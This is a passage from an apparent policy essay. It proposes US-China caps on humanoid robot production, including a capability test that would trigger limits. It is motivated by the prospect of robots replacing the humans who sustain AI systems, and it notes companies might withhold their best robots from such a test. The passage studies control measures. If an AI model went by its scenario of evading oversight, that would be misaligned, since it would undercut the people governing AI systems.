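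Past pledges have had mixed results. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. He acted without waiting for a reply, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. These pledges needed no treaty, but they had no inspections. The European Union promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other rich countries made comparable efforts, but it never adopted the higher target.

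China and the United States would also have to agree on what counts as "matching" robot pledges. If each agreed to make no more than 100,000 humanoids a year, China could not exceed its expected 2026 output, while the United States could still increase its output more than fortyfold. If both agreed to let output no more than double each year, China would keep its lead. They would have to bargain over a ratio, as the naval powers did in 1922. They could begin with pledges that don't need a ratio, such as registering every humanoid or publishing how many do paid work.

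The third design would leave production uncapped until robots passed an agreed test, which would automatically trigger a cap on their numbers. The test might require them to diagnose and repair several kinds of power equipment in unfamiliar places without human help. Governments might accept this more readily than an immediate cap because they would give up nothing if the sceptics were right and robots never passed. Washington has some experience of restricting AI based on its capabilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full release of its GPT-5.6 model after officials judged its capabilities similar to those that had led to restrictions on Anthropic's models.

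The main weakness of the cap is that it could take effect too late. If China made 100,000 humanoids in 2026 and doubled its output every year, it would have made 1.5 million by the end of 2029. That is nearly half of the 3.3 million that might replace everyone who sustains today's AI systems. If a software update enabled robots to pass the test that year, much of the fleet could gain the same skills before the cap had any effect. Companies might also withhold their best robots from the test, and governments would find the cap most expensive just as it took effect.

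An agreement could reduce these problems with an earlier, looser cap on growth and several thresholds instead of one. For example, governments could start registering robots and inspecting their software when robots could do a quarter of the repairs in the test, and slow new production when they could do half. Governments would also have to decide in advance who ran the test and what happened to robots already in service, because agreement would be harder once the robots had passed and each side knew exactly what it stood to lose.
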